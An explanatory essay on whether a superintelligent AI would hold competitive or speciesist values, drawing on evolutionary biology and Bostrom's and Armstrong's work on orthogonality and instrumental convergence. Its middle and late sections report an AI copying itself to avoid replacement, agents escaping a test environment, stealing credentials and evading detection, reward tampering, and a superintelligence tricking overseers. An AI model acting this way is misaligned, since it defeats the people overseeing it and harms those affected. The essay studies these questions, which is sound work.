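# Would a superintelligent AI hold Darwinian or speciesist values? How AI goals arise and why they need not mirror human ones

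## What the question asks

Superintelligence usually means an AI that would far exceed the best humans in almost every cognitive task. Nobody has built one, but philosophers, computer scientists and biologists have long argued over what such a system would want and how it would treat people. Some expect a superior mind to dominate humans as humans dominate other animals. Others see no reason why a machine would want to.

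AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future) sets out the argument that humans control the world mainly because of their cognitive abilities, and that AI will come to have greater ones. People will then no longer decide how the future goes, according to the argument, and most of what would have made it worth having will be lost. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, expects a superintelligent AI to have a strong desire to survive and to gain more control (Fortune, 2025). Writers on the subject most often compare humans to insects. In Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?*, an October 2026 essay from an animal-rights group, a news anchor recalls the ants in her kitchen, which she poisons without hating them. Even Stock (2026),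 who rejects AI doomsday stories, finds it plausible in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* that humans will look like ants to superintelligences within 200 years.

The best-known reply is Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun wrote in 2019. They argue that people confuse intelligence with dominance because intelligence was a key to social dominance among our primate ancestors. In their view, intelligence is a means to a goal and never supplies the goal itself, and AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct because they did not pass through natural selection. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a piece excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, calls it a fallacy that intelligence implies a will to power. The newest scholarly version is *The Evolutionary Origin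 of Values* (Heylighen, 2026), which argues that a living thing's values grow out of its need to keep rebuilding itself to stay alive. By contrast, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, makes outputs for people and takes its goals from their requests.

These two positions address somewhat different questions, although *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on natural selection and AI, presents them as opposites. None of the premises that AI Impacts lists is about what the AI wants, while Zador and LeCun write almost entirely about that. Humans could in principle lose control to a system that didn't want control. Whether that is a real possibility or only a verbal one depends on what a few loosely used terms mean.

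### The terms

Intelligence in this debate means what Legg and Hutter (2005), in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, call an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it. A system that can plan a supply route, win a lawsuit and design a vaccine is intelligent in this sense, whatever purpose it serves. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) argue that a definition fit for all kinds of system should not depend on particular senses, surroundings or goals. They joke that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

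Some writers count good sense about what is worth doing as part of intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent AI that turns everything within reach, people included, into paperclips, because it cares only about the number of paperclips. Pinker replies that a system so oblivious to every other goal would be artificially stupid. He is right by definition if intelligence includes that good sense. But if it means only skill at finding means to an end, the paperclip maker may be brilliant, and the remaining dispute is whether anyone could or would build it.

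*What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, by Rafizadeh, repeats Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a higher bar, describing a superintelligence that outdoes large organisations of humans but is not omnipotent. A chess program that beats every grandmaster meets neither definition, while a system that outdid whole companies and universities at their own work would meet both.

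A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps to reach a final one. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of filing a tax return. Most people file one, but almost nobody has a craving to. They do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of the things they care about. Bostrom uses the example to warn against the word "drive", which readers easily associate with urges such as hunger or ambition. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had used "basic drives" for tendencies that any advanced AI would show unless somebody counteracted them.

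Saying that an AI "wants" something need not imply that it feels anything. Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, the criteria by which a person or system consistently picks some options over others. In this minimal sense, a goal is what a system's choices steer towards. Hinton calls AI systems new "beings"; the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replies that they are interactive fiction, trained to predict the language of actual beings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports the exchange and suggests that the question is much less urgent if Marcus is right. That doesn't seem to follow, because a system without experiences could still steer consistently towards something harmful.

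An agent with Darwinian values has its own survival, spread, status and advantage over rivals as final goals, meaning that it cares about them for their own sake. For example, an AI would hold a Darwinian value if it kept copying itself to new computers after its work was done, simply so that there would be more of it. The term doesn't specify where the values came from, so an AI might hold them without having evolved, for instance by copying them from people.

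Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Someone who minds a dog's pain less than an equal human pain, only because it is a dog's, is a speciesist. Capacity ranking weights interests by cognitive capacity, whatever the species, as when someone would rescue a chimpanzee before a mouse because the chimpanzee can plan and remember. People often confuse the two. In a documentary that Rise for Animals quotes, the campaigner Sam Tucker describes how people justify their speciesism by saying that they are more intelligent than animals and so may do what they want with them. Strictly, that justification is a capacity ranking. The distinction matters for AI, though "species" here has to mean "kind of being", since an AI is not a biological species. An AI that discounted people's interests because they are human would discount even the cleverest person's,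 whereas one that ranked by capacity would give that person's interests more weight than a less capable AI's.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The standard cautionary tale is King Midas, who got what he asked for but not what he intended when everything he touched, including his food, turned to gold. Under this definition, a system that faithfully serves a tyrant is aligned with the tyrant. Heylighen and many others use the word more broadly, to mean agreement with human values in general.

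### The power station

Suppose a company asks an AI to run a very long climate simulation. The AI takes over the controls of a nearby power station and diverts the electricity to its own computers, leaving a town without power. At least three motives would explain this.

The AI may love dominance, in which case it wanted to hold the station and have others depend on it. It may feel something like contempt, knowing that the townspeople need the electricity but giving their need little weight because they are human, or because they are less intelligent than it is. Or the AI may want the electricity only because more power means a better simulation, and the town does not figure in its goal at all. Stephen Hawking illustrated this last case in a Reddit question-and-answer session, which *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprinted. He said that a person in charge of a hydroelectric project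 does not hate ants, but if there is an anthill in the valley to be flooded, too bad for the ants.

Contempt differs from the other two because it removes a reason not to seize a power station but doesn't by itself give the AI a reason to seize one. A contemptuous AI with enough electricity might leave the town alone for years. Contempt also differs from plain indifference because it involves a judgement about how humans rank, which an AI intent on its simulation need not have made.

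The AI's motive makes no difference to the people left without power, but it matters for predicting what the AI will do next. If offered a cheaper and safer supply of electricity, an AI that only wanted the electricity would probably give the station back. An AI that loves dominance would keep it, and would probably try to beat other AI systems too, including where winning does nothing for the simulation. An AI that held people in contempt would show it in decisions where it had nothing to gain, such as how to divide scarce medicine between people and something it ranks higher.

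Usefulness is the hardest of these to infer from past conduct, because it changes with circumstances. Bostrom's example is an AI whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi. It cooperates with people while doing so yields more digits. If destroying them would yield more, he writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Years of good conduct would then be weak evidence of good final goals, and by the same reasoning a single grab for power would hardly show that an AI wants power for its own sake.

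Each motive also needs a different remedy. If the AI loves dominance, developers should look for the cause, perhaps a training process that rewarded beating rivals. If it holds people in contempt, they need to change how it weighs people's interests. Neither change helps much if the AI wants the electricity only because it is useful, since that doesn't require a love of power or a low opinion of anyone. In that case, the developers would have to give it a goal that includes the townspeople, or limit how far it may go in pursuit of the simulation. A good lock on the station's control system helps in all of these cases, as long as the AI can't get past it.

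Something close to this has already happened, on a small scale and with much confusion. In a July 2025 lecture, Hinton described a chatbot that copied itself to another server after researchers told it they would replace it. He concluded, "They want to survive like we do." Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examined the transcripts from Apollo Research, which ran the experiment. The researchers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs and said that nothing else mattered. They had also given it a company email that announced the shutdown and explained how the chatbot might copy itself.

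When the magazine asked Hinton about a survival instinct, he said instead that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will see that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The earlier phrase "like we do" suggests that survival is a final goal, whereas this answer makes it an instrumental one. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects the later answer too, because a person sent to fetch coffee does not try to gather all the world's resources to make sure of getting it. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo holds that an agent that really cared about surviving would put its own existence before any task, and that this would take something like a living body, which falls apart unless it keeps itself going. These explanations of the episode are incompatible. The transcripts do undercut the episode as evidence of a spontaneous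 will to live, but they settle much less about Hinton's second answer, which starts from a goal that somebody else supplied. Because the instructions were so extreme, the transcripts also reveal little about what the chatbot would do under ordinary ones.

### Possible goals, likely goals and behaviour

People arguing about superintelligence often conflate three questions: what goals an AI could have, what goals it is likely to have, and how it would behave given those goals.

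Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. It concerns only what is possible, and he notes in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. If the thesis is true, a superintelligent paperclip maker and a superintelligent nurse are both possible, but the thesis does not help predict which will be built.

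To predict an AI's likely goals, we have to look at how people make AI systems. Bostrom suggests that if the designers are competent, the AI will probably have the goal they intended. If they build it from a human template (he was thinking of a detailed digital copy of a brain), it may inherit that person's motives, though the copying might corrupt them. Language models don't fit either description neatly, because they aren't copied from a brain but, Heylighen argues, still absorb human values from the text they learn from.

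An AI's behaviour depends on its goals and on its situation, including what it can reach, who might stop it and whether it has rivals. Bostrom offers another way to predict that behaviour, using the instrumental reasons that agents with very different final goals would share. This is his only method that can work when nobody knows the AI's final goal.

One exchange in Hawking's session clearly mixes these questions. A biologist wrote to him that organisms compete because of billions of years of selection for reproduction, that nothing suggests an AI would be interested in reproducing, and asked what would interest it instead, which is a question about likely goals. Hawking agreed that a designed AI "can in principle have any drives or goals", then said that it would probably develop a drive to survive and acquire resources as a step towards whatever goal it had. His answer covered possible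 goals and behaviour but left open the biologist's question of which final goals to expect.

Zador and LeCun make a similar jump in the other direction. They claim that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it, and conclude that humans are unlikely to end up controlled by machines. This conclusion also requires that developers succeed in setting the goals they intend, and that those goals give a very capable system no reason to take control. Both may be true, but the article argues mostly from AI's lack of an evolutionary past, which does not establish either.

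Heylighen takes a position on all three. He denies that a language model's intelligence is independent of its values, expects the values it absorbs to be human, and denies that real systems would converge on the same instrumental goals. A reader could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

### Six routes to competitive or hierarchical conduct

Most of the ways an AI might come to compete with humans, or to rank them low, involve its likely goals. The exception is that an AI could behave this way because it is useful, without holding Darwinian or speciesist values.

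- Intelligence: a mind might acquire a will to dominate simply by becoming clever enough, which is the inference that Pinker calls a fallacy.
- Moral reasoning: a superintelligence might work out for itself who matters and how much, and arrive at kindness, as Rafizadeh thinks possible, or at a hierarchy with humans near the bottom.
- Usefulness: survival and resources help with almost any final goal, so an AI with no competitive values might compete for them anyway, an idea that Bostrom calls instrumental convergence.
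- Selection: if the AI systems that spread are the ones that look after themselves, then, as *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues, evolutionary forces could make the most influential AIs selfish.
- Training: a model that learns from human writing might pick up human rivalry and prejudice, or might learn to be civilised much as children do, which is the hope in *Beware Othering AIs*.
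- Ranking by capacity: an AI might accept the principle that more intelligent beings count for more, which many people already apply to animals, and apply it to people.

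## Where competitive drives come from in animals and humans

People who expect an intelligent machine to compete for dominance are mostly generalising from intelligent animals, especially themselves. Evolutionary biology explains fairly well why those animals compete. Natural selection changes a population whenever its members vary, pass on their traits, and leave more or fewer offspring because of those traits. The process has no foresight, and it can produce organisms that compete without knowing what they are competing for.

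### From drifting cells to pecking orders

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky begins with an imaginary single-celled blob in a primordial sea. It works best at 80 degrees Fahrenheit and dies if the water gets much hotter or colder, but it can't do anything about the temperature. Then a mutant appears whose membrane pulses, pushing it about at random. Pulsing uses energy, but it carries the mutant out of the crowd to water with more food, so swimmers soon outnumber the rest. A later mutant swims away from heat because one side of its membrane contracts above 83 degrees. After enough such mutations, the blobs behave as if they were trying to stay alive.

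Natural selection produced hunger, fear and disgust in animals with brains. In Heylighen's example of an inner preference taking the place of selection, an animal that dislikes bitter berries spits them out before the poison can kill it. The animal wants food and safety for their own sake and has no view about how many descendants it leaves. Yudkowsky quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who describe organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers". A drive can therefore outlast the circumstances that made it useful, as when people who use contraception still want sex.

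Competition follows from scarcity. Organisms multiply until food runs short, and after that, whatever one eats is lost to another. A trait that helps an organism take food from its neighbours will spread even if it leaves the whole population worse off. LeCun and Zador get this slightly wrong in Scientific American when they write that natural intelligence emerged to improve the "survival and propagation of the species". A bull elephant that drives off a rival does nothing for elephants in general. Yudkowsky (2006) recounts in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* that early biologists tried to predict evolution by imagining what they would do in its place, and that George Williams and others began to correct the resulting errors in the 1960s. The correction helps LeCun and Zador's argument, since selection among individuals explains why members of the same species fight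 each other.

Fighting risks injury, however, and the biologist John Maynard Smith used a simple model, the hawk–dove game, to work out how much of it to expect. Two animals meet over a resource worth V extra offspring. A "hawk" fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury means C fewer offspring. A "dove" makes threats but retreats from a real attack. Two hawks average (V − C)/2 each, two doves average V/2 each, and a hawk that meets a dove takes the whole V. If C is greater than V, hawks do well while they are rare but badly once they mostly meet each other, and the population settles where the share of hawks is V/C. If a territory is worth one extra offspring and an injury means four fewer, a quarter of the population will be hawks.

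Real animals also take account of their opponent. An animal that can see it is smaller, or remembers losing last time, avoids injury by giving way. When the same animals meet repeatedly, these outcomes settle into a dominance hierarchy. High rank often brings more food or more mates, so selection favours animals that seek rank when they have a good chance of getting it and submit when they don't. This behaviour requires very little intelligence. The phrase "pecking order" comes from studies of hens, and even paper wasps have dominance hierarchies.

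### Why relatives get special treatment

Selection can also favour helping others at one's own expense. The biologist William Hamilton gave the condition in 1964, and biologists now call it Hamilton's rule:

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result. Relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that the recipient shares a given gene with the helper because both inherited it from a recent common ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

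Suppose a bird gives up one chick of its own to help its sister, who then raises three extra chicks. Then r × b is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, so a gene that inclines birds to help like this will tend to spread. Counting copies of the gene gives the same answer. The helper's own chick would have had a one-in-two chance of carrying it, while each niece or nephew has a one-in-four chance, so the three extra chicks carry an average of 3/4 of a copy between them, compared with 1/2 for the lost chick. If the bird helps a cousin instead, r × b is only 0.375, and selection works against the gene unless the cousin raises more than eight extra chicks.

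Instead of doing this calculation, a bird follows a rule of thumb, such as feeding whatever is in its nest, which is why cuckoos can exploit it. Helping non-relatives can also evolve if they help in return. *The Selfish Machine* treats both kinds of altruism as exceptions to a default of cut-throat competition. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that the benefits of selection spill over onto kin and trading partners, while the goals themselves stay centred on the individual.

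Hamilton's rule doesn't directly explain speciesism. Biologists measure relatedness against the population average, so a random stranger of one's own species has a relatedness of about zero. Somebody who puts all humans before all chimpanzees must have other reasons, perhaps a loyalty to family or tribe that culture has extended to the whole species. Under the same rule, an exact copy of an AI program would have a relatedness of 1 to the original. Selection would then favour any help that benefited the copy more than it harmed the helper, but only if selection acted on AI systems.

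### Do cleverer animals care more about rank?

Intelligence itself probably does not produce a will to dominate. Hens and wasps compete for rank, though they are not among the cleverest animals. Octopuses can open jars and solve puzzles, but they mostly lack a standing hierarchy, probably because most species live alone. They do still attack each other. Many octopuses eat smaller ones, and biologists have filmed the residents of a crowded site in Jervis Bay, Australia, driving each other out of their dens.

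LeCun and Zador conclude from orangutans and elephants that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. Orangutans are largely solitary, and the only fighting is occasional, between males over access to females. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males frequently fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. The elephants are the better evidence, because both sexes belong to one intelligent species and differ in what they gain from winning. LeCun and Zador also say that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest, but they give no data. Even if that is true, differences in intelligence among people are tiny beside those between species, as Yudkowsky notes in his 2006 chapter, and only humans become chief executives. Intelligence may therefore greatly help an animal gain power without making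 it want power.

*Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* contradicts the usual popular contrast between violent chimpanzees and peaceful bonobos, two closely related apes, as a description of their overall aggression. Chimpanzee groups do sometimes kill members of other groups, and bonobo groups tolerate each other more. But *Drivers of female power in bonobos* reports that female bonobos form coalitions against other bonobos, and that the victims were male in 85% of cases. Some attacks cause severe injuries, although at most two of 57 attacks on males in two communities between 2016 and 2018 did. Males sometimes stay away from other members of their community for weeks after an attack. Bonobos are therefore a poor example of intelligence without a struggle for power, but they do show that two apes with broadly similar abilities can organise that struggle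 very differently.

These comparisons are enough to refute a simple law that more intelligence brings more dominance-seeking. They don't reliably measure how the two are related, because the cases are few, relatives such as chimpanzees and bonobos are not independent of each other, and there is no agreed scale for comparing an octopus with an elephant. A more important limitation for AI is that all the animals in them evolved, so biologists can't observe what an intelligent creature without an evolutionary past would want.

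### The case that machines need not share these drives

LeCun and Zador claim that intelligence supplies only the means to pursue goals. They compare it to horns or claws, which help an animal dominate but do not make it want to. They accept that superintelligent robot armies might fight a world war, but they expect the robots to remain under human command.

Pinker makes much the same argument in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an excerpt from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He compares the fear of AI conquest to a worry that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. He writes that human reasoning "comes bundled" with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is inherently competitive. A designed system, he argues, might just as easily think like the shmoos in Al Capp's comic strip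 *Li'l Abner*, who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

Pinker also suggests why so many people think otherwise. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he writes that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In 2015 he suggested that AI might equally well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate, which Shermer (2017) quotes in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. Taken as a prediction rather than a joke, this suggestion makes the mistake Pinker objects to, because it uses the psychology of some humans as a guide to machines. Female bonobos are also a counterexample, among apes, to the idea that females have no desire to dominate.

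In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes animal intelligence as a single point or small cloud in a large space of possible intelligences. He says natural selection gave animals strong drives for power, status and reproduction, while the technology that produces AI optimises in a fundamentally different way.

Yudkowsky had used this premise well before any of them, in a 2001 example about retaliation. When a man is punched in the nose, his adrenaline flows and his fists close before he has thought about it. A young AI in the same position might conclude only that it should not stand there next time. Hitting back would be "an incredibly nonobvious solution", because harming the attacker does not in itself achieve anything the AI wants. He said the same of selfishness, which he called something "added to a mind, not something that's taken away", so an unselfish AI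 might never have had an ego to suppress.

His 2006 chapter gives a mathematical reason why such drives don't arise by chance. If an adaptation needs ten genes, each present in half the population and independent of the others, only one individual in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, will have all ten. Selection can therefore build complex adaptations only if nearly every member of the species already has most of the genes required. This is why people everywhere share emotions such as anger and disgust, and why imagining oneself in another person's place works reasonably well. But people also do this with things that share none of these adaptations. Pulp magazine covers, for example, used to show giant insect-like aliens carrying off women, which wrongly assumes that the aliens would be attracted to humans.

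Yudkowsky supports this with an experiment by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. Subjects heard stories about either God or a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. People who said they believed God could be everywhere at once still retold the stories as if he were in one place, doing one thing at a time. The Uncomp group made similar mistakes, though significantly fewer. The experiment shows how easily people apply human assumptions to nonhuman minds, but it tested assumptions about place and attention, not whether people also project a love of dominance.

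Yudkowsky agrees with Pinker up to this point, but he now draws the opposite conclusion about the danger. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that AIs will take revenge for unpaid work, because it assumes humanlike emotions. They reject it even though it would support their view that superintelligent AI is likely to kill everyone. They expect AI to be indifferent to people and to kill them as a side effect, or as a step towards something else. Yudkowsky was more hopeful in 2001, when he called the lack of a selfish goal system the foundation on which to build a friendly AI.

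### What follows from the missing history

The fact that AI did not evolve doesn't show that it will have no drive to dominate, just as never having smoked doesn't show that a person can't get lung cancer. Concluding that AI will lack this drive also requires assuming that natural selection is the only source of such drives, or at least the only likely one. Maarten Boudry, who co-wrote *The Selfish Machine*, acknowledges that he had always assumed this.

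Boudry comes close to defending that premise in *What Does AI Want?*. He thinks the word "goal" misleads people because it covers two different things. An evolved creature has non-negotiable drives, tied to a sense of self, that it carries into every situation. A program has narrow targets that depend on context, and without a request it will sit there "until the end of time". In his view, even a language model that deceives somebody isn't serving itself, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works.

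This account explains fairly well why an AI would probably not have a ready-made animal ego, but it is less convincing as a forecast. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also from If Anyone Builds It, compares the developers of modern AI to natural selection rather than to engineers who design a machine from first principles. On this view, training could leave a system with many shallow impulses, somewhat like a squirrel's, that nobody chose. The essay presents the squirrel comparison as a guess, but drives could arise this way without a struggle for survival. An AI might also learn rivalry from human writing, or acquire it if AI systems come under selection. Boudry accepts that last possibility for evolution in the wild, after millions of rounds.

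A system can also compete without any competitive drive. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no passion for chess and no wish to prove itself. If Anyone Builds It says the computer examined two billion positions per second and picked moves that tended to win. One of Boudry's readers makes a similar point about the 2026 incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The reader sees no malice or ego in it, but does see "functional self-preservation" in the way the agents stole credentials and evaded detection. That label may be too strong, since the agents could have done both simply to finish a task. But in that case a task was enough to produce the conduct, which makes Pinker's 2018 remark that no program had made a move towards taking over the lab less reassuring.

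An AI with no hostile drives would not necessarily be kind. Evolution helps explain both why parents love their children (Hamilton's rule) and why rivals fight (the hawk–dove game), and a machine without an evolutionary past inherits neither tendency. Yudkowsky and Soares mention both fairness and vengefulness among the things a highly intelligent machine could do without. An AI like Pinker's shmoos is possible, but somebody would have to build in the wish to be useful.

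Pinker answers that engineers do build such things in. They develop technology step by step and test it before use, and he argues that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to understand what people meant by their instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it would understand, but worry that it wouldn't care. How well developers can make it care is a question about training and testing. In 2001, when he was still hopeful, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that controls a city's traffic and values only fast journeys. It might start running over pedestrians without hating them or having any ambition for itself.

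## Whether intelligence fixes an agent's final goals

An AI that inherits no drives from evolution has to get its goals from somewhere else. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, intelligence alone doesn't supply them, because almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If the thesis is true, it is a mistake to assume that all sufficiently intelligent minds would end up with much the same aims wherever they started, whether those are the kind aims that optimists expect or the will to dominate that pessimists expect.

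### The thesis and its exceptions

Bostrom wrote in 2012, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph with intelligence along the bottom and final goals up the side. Each point on the graph is a combination of the two, and the thesis is that an agent could exist at almost every point.

The best-known of these agents is the paperclip maximiser, an AI that cares only about paperclips. It could understand metallurgy, finance and human psychology better than anybody, and it would use that knowledge to get more paperclips. It might also know that people would think it pointless and horrible to turn a planet into paperclips, which would help it predict who was likely to interfere. Bostrom mentions it alongside an AI that counts the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.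 He says both are easy to conceive of, but he doesn't predict either.

The usual mathematical model of choice makes the separation easy to see. An agent compares its options by their expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, U(o) is how much the agent values that outcome, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Suppose a factory AI has a load of steel. Plan A has a 90% chance of yielding a million paperclips, and plan B has an 80% chance of yielding 500 hospital beds. An AI that counts paperclips scores plan A at 900,000 and plan B at zero. One that counts beds scores plan A at zero and plan B at 400. The two AIs agree on every fact but choose different plans. Better forecasts would help each AI pursue its own goal but wouldn't bring the two goals closer together.

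Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal also has to play a real part in how the agent makes decisions, which may take some processing power. And a mind that wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, would soon make itself less intelligent.

Some goals need a minimum of intelligence, including enough memory to hold them. A thermostat can't want to preserve parliamentary democracy. But this limit only rules out complex goals for agents with little intelligence. It doesn't undermine the thesis for a superintelligence, which would have more than enough memory. If anything, an agent that becomes more intelligent can have a wider range of goals.

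Bostrom writes about intelligence rather than rationality because some philosophers call certain desires irrational however skilfully a person pursues them. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Bostrom takes no side on whether this is irrational. The man could still be superb at planning, and that skill would make such an agent powerful.

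### Beliefs that might motivate by themselves

An opponent could reply that some beliefs create motives. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, calls this the motivating belief objection. Suppose that anyone who sincerely believes torture is wrong thereby acquires some desire not to torture. More intelligent agents presumably have more true beliefs, so they would acquire more desires of this kind, and a superintelligence would be unable to have certain goals.

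Bostrom first supports the thesis with the Scottish philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. A cook who believes a pan is hot lets go of it only because she doesn't want to get burned. If Hume was right, the objection fails. Philosophers still argue about this, so Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

Even if beliefs can motivate action, an agent's intelligence might not fix its final goals, for any of three reasons. The agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override what its beliefs prompt it to do, as a smoker's craving can override a sincere belief that he ought to stop. Even a very intelligent agent might not form the beliefs that would motivate it. Or the system might be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, though it still steers effectively towards a goal.

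*Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* argues that a staunch moral realist, someone who holds that there are moral facts to discover, would reject the idea of an overriding desire and see moral beliefs as the most likely to override desires. It finds it harder to rebut the suggestion that intelligence might not bring moral beliefs at all, since an agent that makes paperclips may need to be right about steel and wire but not about good and evil. It treats an AI with nothing resembling beliefs or desires as barely imaginable, and leaves that case open.

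The appeal to overriding desires seems stronger than this assessment suggests. The orthogonality thesis is about possible agents, so it requires only that some possible mind could have a craving stronger than its moral beliefs. The realist has to show that no possible mind could have such a craving, which is much harder than showing that moral beliefs usually motivate people.

### Armstrong's route from ideal agents to real ones

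Stuart Armstrong offers the fullest defence of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He concedes that it is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be much less efficient. Others are too unwieldy to use, because an agent might need twenty years each time it checks what its goal is. Setting these aside, he argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He doesn't argue separately about unintelligent agents, because any agent can be made less intelligent.

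He starts from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, favours the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It receives the reward as a stream of numbers, and its formula is the same whatever those numbers stand for. AIXI will do whatever raises the number of paperclips if the reward goes up with each new paperclip, and it will cure patients if the reward goes up with each patient cured. No computer could run AIXI, but it shows that planning ability, even in its most extreme form, doesn't determine an agent's goals.

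It is less clear that AIXI shows an agent could *care* about any object whatever. AIXI maximises the numbers it receives, so if it could tamper with the paperclip counter, it might fake a high reading instead of making paperclips. Armstrong mentions that measuring a goal raises subtle difficulties but sets them aside.

Armstrong extends the argument from AIXI to machines that could exist by imagining a being with AIXI's impossible resources and some goal G. The being must design an AI that could run in our world and would pursue G for it. If the being succeeds, its design is a physically possible, highly intelligent agent with goal G. It doesn't matter that the being itself could not exist, because the argument is only about whether such an agent is possible.

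Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore claim that, for some G, even this designer would fail to build an efficient agent with that goal. They must also claim that a human society would fail, even with a million years, vast resources and a compelling reason to try, such as a credible threat to destroy it. They must hold that no training or evolutionary pressure could produce the agent either. Finally, they must deny that a rich and highly motivated society could achieve G by its own efforts, since a society organised around G would itself be an efficient agent with that goal.

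This is an argument from implausibility, not a proof. As Armstrong says, the later claims all follow from the denial that an efficient agent with goal G can exist, and they only show how strong that denial is. A determined opponent could accept them all. But for a goal like making paperclips, it is very hard to see what would stop the society from building such an agent.

### From possible machines to ones people could build

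Even if such agents could exist, people might be unable to build them. Armstrong next assumes people can build human-level AI and asks which goals they could give it. For an AI with a separate utility function, like the factory AI above, the thesis is trivially true because a programmer could replace one function with another. Humans and neural networks have no separate utility function, so he needs other arguments for them.

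He suggests that if any human being has ever had a goal, people could build an AI that has it too. That includes the goals of religious saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. To go further, he considers a hostage with a gun to his head, who will fill in forms or push buttons with great care and is no less intelligent than before. A designer could combine both parties in one machine, with a capable part that dreads deletion and a simple part that checks progress towards a goal G and threatens to delete the capable part. The machine would pursue G, though the capable part has no interest in G for its own sake.

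The hostage arrangement is much less convincing for a superintelligence, which might disarm the gunman. Armstrong admits that a related proposal, in which a committee of human-level AIs supervises a superintelligent one, fails if the superintelligence can trick or seduce any group of such overseers.

His best argument at this level uses an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that only answers questions about what would happen if somebody took a given action. A human-level AI with goal G could ask an attached oracle about the results of each of its options and take the one that leads to the most G. Together they form a superintelligent agent with goal G. An opponent has to say that no such oracle is possible. But any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions, so the opponent would have to hold that this ability disappears whenever somebody puts it to a different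 use.

Armstrong distinguishes two rival views. Under "convergence", every superintelligence that people design would have one of a small set of goals. Under "incompleteness", large categories of goals would merely be out of reach. Against convergence, he argues that builders with an immoral goal would try to stop their AI from becoming moral, and that convergence requires them to fail every time, even if warned. He also quotes an online commenter who wondered how good a chess computer would have to get before it began feeding the hungry. He admits that his arguments are weaker against incompleteness. For AIs that people could actually build, he claims only to have made the thesis more likely, and settles for the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains final goals extremely little.

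### Possible does not mean likely or easy

A person could accept all of this and still have no idea what the first superintelligence will want. How likely a goal is depends on the process that produces it. Most possible strings of a million letters are gibberish, but most library books are not, because authors don't choose letters at random. Similarly, the claim that all final goals are equally likely is hardly meaningful until someone specifies how they are chosen, and neither Bostrom nor Armstrong describes a process that would make them equally likely.

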